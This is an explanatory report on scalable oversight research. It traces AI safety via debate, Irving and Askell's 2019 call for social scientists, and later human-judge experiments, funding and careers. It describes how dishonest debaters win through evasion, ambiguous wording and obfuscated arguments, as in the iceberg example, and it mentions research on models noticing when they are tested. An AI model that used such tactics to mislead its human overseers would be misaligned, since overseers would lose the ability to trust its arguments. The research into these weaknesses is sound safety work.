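# Why AI labs' social scientists moved away from scalable oversight experiments: the competing explanations and the evidence

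## The 2019 call for social scientists and five explanations for what followed

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on tasks people cannot reliably judge unaided. Some researchers, including Bridgers, Jain and colleagues in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call it amplified oversight. The problem arises when companies train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they like. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of raters who read a program and cannot tell whether it will run.

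In February 2019, "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, argued that safety research had neglected the people whose judgments it relies on. It called for social scientists to run experiments on how well humans judge, and OpenAI announced that it would hire some. Today the social scientists at frontier AI labs (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) mostly study jobs, product use, persuasion and users' wellbeing. This looks like a drift away from the 2019 programme, though that depends partly on what the paper asked for, which was narrower than its title suggests.

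### Debate, consultancy and the judge

The programme grew out of a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge, human in the original proposal, reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems learn by playing it against each other many times, as Go programs do.

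In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way. The Alaska debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if the Alaska debater has no answer, Bali wins. The judge may never have thought about passports, but an opponent with a reason to look for flaws raised the issue, and the judge only had to follow two short claims.

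This debate leaves out some possible points, such as beaches and the price of flights. Irving and colleagues describe the full case for an answer as a tree of every possible point and counterpoint, which is too large to show to anyone. Two strong opponents follow a single path through the tree, each choosing the arguments most likely to win, so the result of that path is evidence about the rest. The method depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues called central, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

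Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer, Alaska or Bali, whether or not it is the better choice. The judge may ask questions before accepting or rejecting the answer. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2023, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), and experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, treat consultancy as a simulation of ordinary RLHF, where a persuasive system faces no opponent. If debate is worth using, judges should be right more often after a debate than after a consultancy.

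Irving and colleagues also made a mathematical argument for debate, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. H reads a statement and returns true or false. If H must answer a question q alone, as H(q), supervision reaches only the problems a computer can solve quickly (the class P). If an AI system proposes an answer x and H only checks it, the formula becomes ∃x H(q, x), and supervision reaches the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly (NP). Adding an opponent gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that the first debater has a move x that wins against every reply y. With enough turns, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long they take.

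Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number, and Bob says she is lying. Alice must then give the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, and they repeat this until they disagree only about whether one number is prime, which H can check.

The theorem assumes a judge that never gets the small steps wrong, but people do. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results only analogies and left the question of real judges to experiments. In their one full experiment, the judge was an image classifier, not a person. It saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels. The researchers had also built a website where people could play a similar game, but had tested it only informally.

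### What Irving and Askell argued

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so an AI system has to learn them from people's answers to many questions. Those answers will reflect people's biases, gaps in knowledge, and limited ability to think through hard problems. Debate could help by bringing out the reasons behind an answer, but it could also do harm, since a judge who likes hearing a prejudice confirmed will train the debaters to confirm it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify good reasoning if people's judging ability was above some threshold, and bad reasoning if it was below. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on, and they admitted that the threshold itself was only an intuition.

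Irving and Askell proposed using people in place of AI debaters, because the language models of 2019 could not hold a real debate in natural language. Two humans argue, one of them assigned to lie, and a third judges. This needs no machine learning, but it does need someone who can run experiments on people, and most AI safety researchers did not know how.

Their own informal trials make that last step convincing. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge, who saw nothing else of it. The honest debater usually won. But Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could ruin the game by asking each side to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar would struggle to invent details that fast, but an AI might not. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood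 the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could not see the misunderstanding, so they never corrected it. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let judges ask questions, and every judge got it right.

Seven research questions followed:

1. How well do people judge debates by default, with no selection or training?
2. Can experimenters tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does judging ability carry over from one subject to another?
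4. Can training make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer more reliably?
6. Do restrictions on debaters, such as a rule of calm factual statements, make debates easier to judge?
7. Do groups judge better than individuals?

All seven concern the judge or the way experimenters put questions and arguments to the judge, so they remain relevant once machines learn to debate. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", following Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and had shown that brief training helped ordinary forecasters.

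Irving and Askell wanted experimenters. The paper names several fields, from experimental psychology to political science, but when Askell presented the ideas at the EA Global conference in London in 2018, she asked specifically for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists who could scale up and run the studies. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the post that announced the paper, promised full-time jobs for such people and described a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, whose participants continued to meet. A labour economist who works with payroll records does not fit this description. A lab could therefore employ many more social scientists than it did in 2019 and still have nobody doing the work Irving and Askell wanted, without anyone having changed subject.

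### What they feared would go wrong

Irving and Askell listed their own reasons for doubt, several of which resemble explanations people might later give for what happened to the programme.

Irving and Askell's requirements for a good experimental task were hard to meet together. The experimenters must know the true answer, yet a false answer must look plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, which suggests using domain experts, but experts are expensive and may be bad at lying. The study also needs enough questions and people for statistical significance. They thought there might be no single experiment that met every requirement, and that running many would take longer and could miss interactions between them.

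Another explanation is the effort needed to train debaters. Experiments have to test how a judge copes with the best possible liar, because a trained AI would become one. An experimenter therefore has to find or train strong human debaters before measuring any judge, and may have to start again whenever the task changes. A weak liar makes debate look safer than it is. "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" treated this as the most worrying kind of error, in which an experiment approves a method that does not work.

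The last worry in "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" was whether results from three humans would generalise to two future AI systems and a human, which Irving and Askell called "a hard ask". Training methods would also change. They expected what was learned about humans to carry over at least partly, reasoning that the algorithms may change but humans will not.

### The debaters were temporary and the judge was not

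Irving and Askell meant the all-human experiments to last "at least until ML systems can participate" in debates of the complexity that interested them. When someone at her talk asked whether she was faking the AI, Askell said she was for the time being, because the language models did not yet exist. The paper's diagram ends with two machines arguing before a human, and Irving and Askell expected research on machines and research on people to merge. Human debaters therefore disappeared from experiments as planned, after models learned to argue fluently. Evidence of drift from the plan has to come from the judge's role instead.

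*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed replacing the debaters with people, but never proposed replacing the human judge. The 2018 work on debate did allow for model judges, but only ones trained on human judgements. Irving and colleagues noted that human time is expensive and suggested training a model on human verdicts to score most of the debates. OpenAI's plain-language post on the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), allowed for judges that were "models trained from sparse human judgements". The 2018 paper also described how to check such a model, by showing the same debate to the model and to a human and seeing how closely they agree. The stand-in judge in later experiments is a weaker language model that hasn't first learned from human verdicts on debates. Such an experiment can show whether a weak model benefits from debate, but it answers none of the seven questions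 unless someone also shows that people judge as the model does.

### Three meanings of "drift"

People who say that social science at AI labs moved away from oversight could mean that social scientists left the work, that the experiments stopped, or that other people continued the experiments. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

The claim that social scientists left this work assumes that they had joined it. OpenAI did follow the 2019 paper with research. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a team called "Reflection-Humans" that worked on debate in the second half of 2019, and names four main researchers, including Irving. The staffing record is the place to check whether any of the four came from the social sciences.

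Scalable oversight experiments with human participants continued outside the AI labs, whether they stopped at the labs or only became less common there. Carro and colleagues, most of them at Argentine universities, collected 507 human judgments for their 2026 study. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, all at Brown University, analysed the verdicts of 369 people on AI-written debates about detective stories. Neither study has an author at a lab. UK AISI describes a set of open problems as inspired by Irving and Askell's paper and still recommends human participants wherever models cannot yet carry out an oversight method.

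### The rival explanations

There are five competing explanations. The first is that social scientists moved to product and policy work because, once hundreds of millions of people used chatbots, managers and governments wanted to know about jobs, persuasion and mental health, and answering those questions took the same skills. The second is that language models became cheap substitutes for human judges. In a 2025 keynote, which Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving himself described "a strong drive in ML to automate away human feedback", but added that researchers still check data and outputs by hand.

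One explanation is that human experiments are slow and noisy, and of the five it is the one Irving and Askell came closest to predicting. But most of the expense they feared came from human debaters, and Liu and colleagues used AI debaters instead. They paid each judge $4.50 for about 15 minutes, so 400 completed sessions cost $1,800 before bonuses and platform fees, which is trivial for a lab. Noise is harder to dismiss, since their sample was large enough to show that manipulative rhetoric shifts verdicts overall but too small to confirm the effect of any one technique.

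The fourth candidate explanation is that sandwiching displaced the 2019 programme. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use a model to answer questions, and the experimenters score their answers against those of experts. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes similar question-answering experiments from 2022, which tested whether a model's help brings non-expert supervisors closer to expert judgment. If this explanation is right, the experiments kept their human participants but dropped the elaborate setup of debaters and trained judges that called for a specialist.

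The fifth explanation is reputation. Researchers gain more from papers that their peers cite and journalists report, and companies gain from visible work on social harms. This is hard to tell apart from product and policy demand, because both lead to studies of jobs and wellbeing. But demand should also produce a good deal of internal research that outsiders never see, while reputation should favour work that a lab can publish.

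The record suggests two more explanations. Debate may have disappointed its early supporters. UK AISI credits OpenAI's human studies with the discovery that dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments whose flaw is too hard to find. The programme may also have left with its founders. Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind and is now chief scientist at the UK institute, where he helped write a successor to the 2019 call. That paper, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), describes the cognitive and social properties of human judgments in AI training as "strikingly under-examined". This is an informed opinion, but it is somewhat weaker evidence of neglect because it comes from people whose institute funds research on the subject.

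| Explanation | When the drift would begin | Who would leave the work | What would replace the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and policy demand | Late 2022 onwards, with mass use of chatbots | Social scientists already at labs, while new hires go straight to other topics | Surveys, usage data, studies of jobs and wellbeing |
| Stand-in judges | Around 2023, once models could follow an argument | Human participants first, then the staff who ran studies with them | The same debates, with a weaker model as judge |
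| Slowness and noise | 2019–20, with the first experiments | Researchers with direct experience of human studies | Anything faster, including theory and model-only tests |
| Sandwiching | 2021–22, once models could help non-experts | Specialists in debate design; machine-learning staff stay | Human studies with a chat model and an expert benchmark |
| Reputation | Gradually, with no clear date | Researchers who depend on publications | Public reports and conference papers |
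| Flaws in debate | 2020, after the OpenAI team's findings | Everyone working on debate, whatever their training | New protocols and mathematical theory |
| Departure of founders | When each founder left | The founders, then close colleagues | Little at the old employer, the same programme at the new one |

Several of these explanations could be true together, and the timing of the decline will largely show which are likely. Stand-in judges cannot explain a decline that began before models were able to judge, nor can mass use of chatbots explain one that began before late 2022. If the labs had already let human-judge experiments lapse by 2021, the likelier causes are the slowness of the work, the flaws in debate and the founders' departures. If the labs were still running them in 2023, the case for stand-in judges and product demand becomes much stronger.

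## Who has run oversight experiments with people since 2018

Labs never entirely stopped running oversight experiments with people, but after about 2020 they did little with human judges of debates, the work Irving and Askell had asked for. University researchers took over most of that work. The labs' programme had been very small. OpenAI's debate team of 2019 had four main researchers, one of whom had a background in psychology, so any move by social scientists away from debate experiments there would have begun with about one person.

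### The experiments and who led them

OpenAI ran the first experiments, starting with informal games and trials in 2018 and early 2019, followed by a dedicated debate project in the second half of 2019. Groups at New York University came next with Parrish and colleagues (2022) and Michael and colleagues (2023), both of which UK AISI recommends to people who want to run their own human studies. Khan and colleagues (2024) then tested AI debaters with both human and model judges. Akbir Khan has a doctorate in computer science, according to ARM Fund's *Akbir Khan*, a notice of a 2023 grant for his work on debate.

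Labs meanwhile tried other ways of helping human judges. Bowman and colleagues ran a sandwiching study at Anthropic in 2022. That year, OpenAI researchers including Long Ouyang published a paper on models that write critiques to help human evaluators. At Google DeepMind, Bridgers and colleagues studied human raters who had an AI assistant.

Recent studies are large by the standards of 2019. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) surveyed 650 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research participants, about their beliefs on COVID-19. It then selected 68 judges, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptical, and kept 51 of them for the debates. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies of ways to help a human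 judge who works with a strong model.

In the table, a dash marks an affiliation or a background that remains unconfirmed.

| Year | Experiment | Institution | Background of the leaders | Did a social scientist lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues: pixel game, informal | OpenAI | Machine learning | No |
| 2018–19 | Irving and Askell: human debates, informal | OpenAI | Machine learning, philosophy | No |
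| 2019 | Barnes and colleagues: human debates on physics problems | OpenAI | Psychology (Ouyang), otherwise technical | One of four |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues: arguments about reading passages | NYU | Linguistics | Borderline |
| 2022 | Bowman and colleagues: sandwiching | Anthropic | Language technology | No |
| 2022 | Self-critiquing models that assist human evaluators | OpenAI | Machine learning; Ouyang a co-author | No |
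| 2023 | Michael and colleagues: human debaters and judges | NYU | Language technology | No |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues: AI debaters | University College London and others | Computer science | No |
| 2025 | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: AI debaters | – | – | – |
| 2025 | *Confirmation bias*: help for judges | – | – | – |
| 2025 | Bridgers and colleagues: raters with an AI assistant | Google DeepMind | Psychology (Bridgers) | Yes |
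| 2026 | Carro and colleagues: debates on scientific discoveries | Mostly Argentine universities | – | – |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues: AI debates on detective stories | Brown University | – | – |
| 2026 | Shi and colleagues: human, AI and combined judgements | – | – | – |

The two clear cases of a psychologist leading an oversight experiment, Ouyang and Sophie Bridgers, both come from labs. Bridgers has a doctorate in psychology, and her study appeared six years after Irving and Askell called for social scientists. It tested assistance for raters rather than debate, but was otherwise close to what they wanted, because a trained experimenter measured how well people judge AI output and what helps them do it. Her study is an exception to the claim that lab social scientists have abandoned oversight.

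The background of a study's leader is only a rough guide to the quality of its psychology. Liu and colleagues made participants pass a comprehension check and judge a practice debate first. They set a minimum reading time for each turn and asked about bias only after the verdict, so that judges would not look for it. Carro and colleagues recorded what each judge believed before the debate, because any method looks good when the judge already knows the answer. Experimental psychologists routinely take such precautions, and a team without a psychologist can copy them. Irving and Askell's 2019 argument that machine-learning researchers could not run these studies was weaker by 2026.

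### How large the original programme was

In *Safety at OpenAI*, a talk given in April 2019, two months after the paper came out, Irving divided the company's safety work into four subteams. One, Reflection, tried to learn what people want by asking them questions. The other three worked on interpreting neural networks, on robustness and on forecasting how networks improve with size. Irving's slides on Reflection included a list of ways to make debate safer, headed by "Study humans!", and he said OpenAI was "actively trying to hire" social scientists for this.

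The Reflection-Humans team then ran the debate experiments in the second half of the year. Its main researchers were Irving, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang. Barnes and colleagues thank four contractors by name for taking part in debates. They thank Askell, who wrote the 2019 call with Irving, only for helpful conversations. She wasn't an experimentalist either. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell*, a profile from about that time, she was a research scientist in ethics and policy at OpenAI, her topics included safety via debate, and her philosophy doctorate was on infinite ethics.

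No public record names anyone OpenAI hired through its February 2019 notice for social scientists. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had hired Barnes, but he did not connect her to the notice. Ouyang fits the description best and was on the team within months, though he may have joined OpenAI for other reasons or before the notice appeared. The record supports only that OpenAI advertised for social scientists and had one person who fit that description on its debate team later that year.

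Social scientists had few places outside OpenAI to do this work. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computational cognitive scientist looking for such a job put the number of openings at "0-2 per year". At the time, DeepMind was advertising a single position. OpenAI had been hiring earlier, and so had Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break hard questions into easier ones. The figure is one person's guess in a deliberately casual post, but the writer was well placed to make it, having run an experiment with thousands of participants, and would have been an obvious candidate for these jobs.

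The writer also warned that the title of the 2019 paper misled people, since the job called for a few researchers with doctorates who could program, analyse data and talk to machine-learning staff. An applicant for the DeepMind job reported that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms but not research with human participants. If that was typical, labs were choosing people for technical skill even for experiments on humans.

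The post may also have added a little to the drift away from oversight experiments. It advised social scientists who cared about AI safety to consider technical research, governance, support roles or building the community of safety researchers. The writer admitted that running human experiments designed to imitate AI systems sounded "*not fun*", because such experiments are not really about understanding people. Irving and Askell had asked whether social scientists could be useful to AI safety, but their list of worries did not include whether a psychologist would enjoy the work.

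### Ouyang's move from debate to InstructGPT

Ouyang's career is the closest thing to a direct test of the idea that product work drew social scientists away. He was a graduate student and postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's CoCoLab, which studies cognition with computer models and lists him among its alumni, along with Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) gives their affiliation as Stanford's psychology department.

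That paper was about designing experiments, the skill Irving and Askell thought AI safety lacked. A scientist writes down the competing theories as formal models and describes the possible experiments. For each experiment, a program works out what people would do under each theory. It then calculates the expected information gain, which is how far the result would shift the scientist's confidence between the theories, averaged over the possible results. If two theories of how people guess the next item in a sequence predict the same guess, an experiment with that sequence can't distinguish them, so the program looks for a sequence where their predictions differ. Ouyang and colleagues tried the method on two problems from cognitive psychology, predicting sequences and sorting things into categories.

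Six years later he was first author of *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. The team took GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and trained it further on answers that hired labellers had written and on their rankings of the model's own answers. People preferred the result to the original GPT-3, even when the new model had only 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. This was ordinary RLHF, the method whose limits debate was supposed to overcome. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

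So a psychologist did go from debate experiments to training a product. There are several reasons not to read too much into it.

Like him, Christiano and Askell co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which lists Barnes in its acknowledgements among the many people whose comments helped shape the research. That covers all five of the people most closely linked to OpenAI's debate work except Irving, who had gone to DeepMind. Two of the three authors were not social scientists. RLHF seems to have drawn the whole group, so an explanation that applies only to social scientists would not account for most of the move.

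The move also started early. Long Ouyang's entry in a computer-science bibliography lists papers on learning to summarise from human feedback in 2020, and on summarising whole books and answering questions with a web browser in 2021. He had therefore changed subject two years before chatbots reached a mass audience. Product demand could still have contributed, because OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and had customers who wanted a model that followed instructions. That makes the early date weaker evidence against product demand.

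Ouyang also kept working on oversight, though he gave up debate between people. The same bibliography lists him as an author of a 2022 paper on how self-critiquing models could help human evaluators find faults. His later work still depended on human judgement, but mostly for training data, and the reliability of the judges was no longer the main subject.

### Where the others went

Barnes left to found METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Christiano left to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that began with theoretical work on alignment. Askell joined Anthropic. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), a researcher's write-up of the lab's debate work, lists Askell and Irving in its acknowledgements, so both still had some connection to the subject four years after the call.

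Irving has changed organizations the most. At Google DeepMind, his projects included Sparrow, a chatbot trained to answer factual questions. He then worked at UK AISI, which he has also left. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview conducted in June 2026, introduces him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit.

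Resolution's first list of research areas includes scalable oversight, learning theory, complexity theory, the "personas" that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy, but not psychology or cognitive science. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he wants to write mathematical models of how oversight would work with superhuman systems and test particular obstacles in small experiments. He still credits OpenAI's experiments with people with finding the obfuscated-argument problem before theory did, but his own emphasis has moved towards mathematics, even though he works at a nonprofit with no product to sell.

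This partly fits the explanation that the programme left with its founders. The human side of the 2019 agenda moved with Irving to the UK institute, which has kept it, but it doesn't seem to have moved with him to Resolution.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's cognitive science agenda is the closest current successor to the 2019 paper. It contains eight sample problems on human error in the judgements that train AI models, and several closely match the 2019 questions. On telling good judges from bad, the institute asks whether to give less weight to raters whose confidence does not match their accuracy. On group judgement, it asks whether pooling many raters' answers improves training, and whether raters should discuss their preferences before giving them. Other problems are newer, such as how much time a rater should spend on each answer, given that more reflection means less training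 data.

UK AISI also proposes specific tests of complete oversight methods on people. One is to test cross-examination again. In this variation on debate, which the OpenAI team designed, a debater may question an earlier copy of the opponent and quote any contradiction to the judge. People can't be copied, so an experimenter has to approximate this, for instance by having a team of two play each side. Michael and colleagues left cross-examination out of their 2023 study. A second proposal is the first human test of prover-estimator debate, a 2025 method meant to avoid obfuscated arguments under certain conditions. A third is to make small changes to what participants see and check whether the outcome changes a lot. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on that question.

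The money came through the Alignment Project, a fund the institute launched in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, chosen from more than 800 applications. Total funding was then £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Anthropic was also a backer. The fields the institute mentions include cognitive science, mathematics, learning theory and economics.

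It is unconfirmed whether any of the 60 grants pays for people to judge debates. None of the three projects the institute described in its announcement is an experiment with human judges. One group is building an AI system that tracks how reliable its information is, another is applying the economics of incentives to AI, and the third wants to make model training more predictable. Two awards that universities and institutes publicised themselves are no closer to such an experiment. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) is about whether models can tell that someone is testing them, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers work by professors of management science and statistics.

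UK AISI is interested in the human side of oversight, but only one of the seven expert advisers it lists, Marcelo Mattar of NYU, holds a post in psychology. In February the institute said that applications for the next round of funding would open in the summer. According to a later notice, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to make other academic grants. A list of open problems can keep a research programme visible for years even if nobody is working on them, and so far there is better evidence that UK AISI has asked for human debate experiments than that it has paid for any.

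### University groups

NYU did more than any other university to keep debate with human judges going. In a talk published by the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI as *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of NYU said his group's main agenda was human-moderated debate between AI systems. He traced it to the 2018 paper and to later work by Irving, Askell and Barnes, among others, and credited a collaborator at Anthropic with turning the idea into a coherent plan.

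Bowman works on language technology, which was typical of the university researchers who received money for such work. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects that used deep learning. Recipients under one heading, "Techniques for enhancing human feedback", included Bowman and two others in his field, Yoav Artzi at Cornell and Greg Durrett in Texas. A psychologist who wanted to study judges without training any models would have had a hard time qualifying, because the call was for projects with deep learning systems. Independently of the labs, funders therefore helped decide which discipline took over the 2019 programme.

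### What the comparison with labs can show

Human-judge experiments cost about the same everywhere, and labs are far richer than the universities that kept running them. If the price of participants had been the main obstacle, universities should have stopped first, so the fact that they continued is fairly strong evidence against that explanation.

The university experiments are weaker evidence against the explanation that these studies are too slow. A year-long study suits a doctoral student, who has several years to write a dissertation. In a lab, the same year may cover several generations of models, and the staff running the study could be working on the next one instead. Slowness may therefore explain why labs moved away even though universities tolerate the delay, but that explanation is then hard to separate from one based on incentives.

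Labs also seem to have the most reason to want the results, because only they train the most capable models and could apply a better way of judging immediately. They left most debate experiments to others, which suggests that they expected little from the experiments or could get the answers without running them. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Anthropic staff helped develop NYU's agenda, and OpenAI and Anthropic both put money into the UK fund. A lab that supports outside research is still interested in the question, even if it employs nobody to study it.

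Published papers are also a poor record of what labs do internally. Labs pay many people to rate model outputs and have good reason to test which instructions and raters produce better data. Some of those tests may amount to human-judge experiments, and labs have little reason to publish them. University researchers gain little from a study they don't publish, so the table may exaggerate the difference between labs and universities.

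The number of university studies grew after AI debaters replaced human ones. Some of that growth probably has nothing to do with the labs' withdrawal, since a university team that could not have afforded skilled human debaters in 2019 could now spend its budget on judges.

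## First-hand accounts of the early human debate experiments

The OpenAI team that ran human debate experiments in 2019 complained that they were slow and noisy, as we would expect if those problems made experiments with people unsuitable for a lab. The team stopped using crowd workers, who rushed, and stopped making statistical comparisons, which took too long, but each time it continued human debates in a less demanding form. It could not overcome a flaw in debate itself, which Barnes later gave as her reason for moving on.

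### From crowd workers to colleagues

The project began in the third quarter of 2019 with a plan for a conventional psychology experiment. Barnes and colleagues describe two people taking turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, one honestly defending the correct answer and the other defending a worse one. The team intended to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was the judges' accuracy before they had read anything. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support the right answer or the wrong one. This second baseline is similar to consultancy, except that the judges couldn't ask questions.

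The team tried several kinds of question, including some where the debaters could read a whole text and the judge saw only quotations from it. They settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for understanding more than calculation, but good questions were scarce even there. They dropped one about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody on the team could explain why, and a debater who can only point to a video gives no argument to examine. Other questions failed when someone tried to argue for the wrong answer and found a fairly reasonable case for it.

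The Mechanical Turk workers who judged the debates tried to finish as fast as possible, even when the team screened for clever ones. The researchers also suspected that judges needed to talk to the debaters. They switched to better judges who could do that, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. This is the account's most useful observation for weighing the noise explanation, because careful judges should have fixed the problem if careless ones were its main cause. Barnes and colleagues give no figures for how often the good judges failed, so the observation rests on the researchers' impressions.

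They responded by changing what counted as success. Judges should now pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and everyone involved should feel that the liar was at a basic disadvantage. Their main reason was safety. In theory, debate gives the honest side a systematic advantage, and a lab that wants to train superhuman systems this way needs that advantage to be large, so beating a baseline by a few points would not be enough. Delay was also a reason, though apparently a lesser one. They said the new target was much quicker to measure than a statistical comparison, which let them change the rules faster.

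By the end of 2019 the team was mostly using people from its own circle as debaters and judges. They would run some debates, look for how the dishonest debater was winning, write a rule to prevent it, and start again. If a set of rules seemed to work, they planned to try to break it with harder questions, outside testers and cash bounties.

### What the new target saved

A standard approximation gives the number of judgments an experimenter needs in each condition to tell two accuracies, p and q, apart:

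n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual conventions of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. Telling 60% accuracy from 70% takes 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350 judgments per condition.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Judgments needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 17 |
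| 60% and 80% | about 80 |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |

The approximation is poor for samples as small as 17, but the contrast is large enough to survive that.

A lab could easily collect 350 judgments per condition, since two conditions at ten minutes a judgment take about 117 hours. But the formula only works if the judgments are independent, and they aren't when many workers read the same transcript, because one clever lie will mislead many of them. If 35 people read each transcript and a tenth of the variation in their verdicts comes from the transcript itself, the requirement rises by a factor of 4.4, to about 1,550 judgments per condition. Using more transcripts would reduce that number, but skilled debaters would have to write them, on questions that were already scarce. The biggest problem was that the rules kept changing, and every change would have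 needed a new comparison.

With the 90% target, the team can usually tell from ten debates whether a set of rules works, and can see within an afternoon that one has failed. A judge who is guessing between two answers gets nine or more out of ten right about 1% of the time, and a method that works 90% of the time produces six or fewer right answers about as rarely.

This approach can't reveal a modest improvement. Several of Irving and Askell's seven questions, such as whether training improves judges or whether groups beat individuals, could easily depend on differences of ten points or less, which a team looking only for something close to 90% will not find. The switch also probably left less for a social scientist to do, since recruiting participants, designing controls and analysing noisy data matter much less when colleagues are playing a game to break it. So while the OpenAI team was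 still working with people, slowness seems to have pushed it away from the kind of experiment the 2019 paper proposed.

### The iceberg and cross-examination

In the early free-text debates, liars won by being evasive. One debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The liar pretended not to understand, asked what varying density meant, and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

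Barnes and colleagues therefore structured the debates. Both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, each with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. If a debater disputed an objection, the next round dealt only with that objection. The rounds became narrower, and the judge mostly had to decide who was right in the last one.

That made it harder to change the subject but easier to exploit vague words. In one puzzle an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water, and the liar argued:

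- When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases.
- Therefore the water spills over.

A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so losing the air does not change how much water is displaced, and the water stays in the tub. But "the iceberg" can mean the ice together with the bubble or the ice alone, and the ice alone does take up more space below the waterline once it has sunk into the place the bubble used to fill. If the honest debater attacked the first step, the liar said "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which made that step true. If the honest debater attacked the second step, the liar said it meant the ice and bubble together, which made that step true as well, because the water would have spilled if their combined displacement had increased. No single meaning makes both steps true, but a judge who looks closely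 at only one step will not notice.

The judge cannot just penalize vagueness, because a 250-character limit forces the honest debater to be vague too. Explaining the trick also takes space, and Barnes and colleagues found that pointing it out didn't work reliably, even for a concept as familiar as volume. They expected the problem to be much worse for less familiar ones.

Their remedy was to let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent. The honest debater asks whether "displacement" in that sentence covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the convenient answer. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step about spilling, and if it says "ice and air", the step about sinking. If its answers are inconsistent, the honest debater quotes them to the judge. The questioning takes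 place outside the main debate, so only what a debater quotes from it uses any of the judge's ten minutes.

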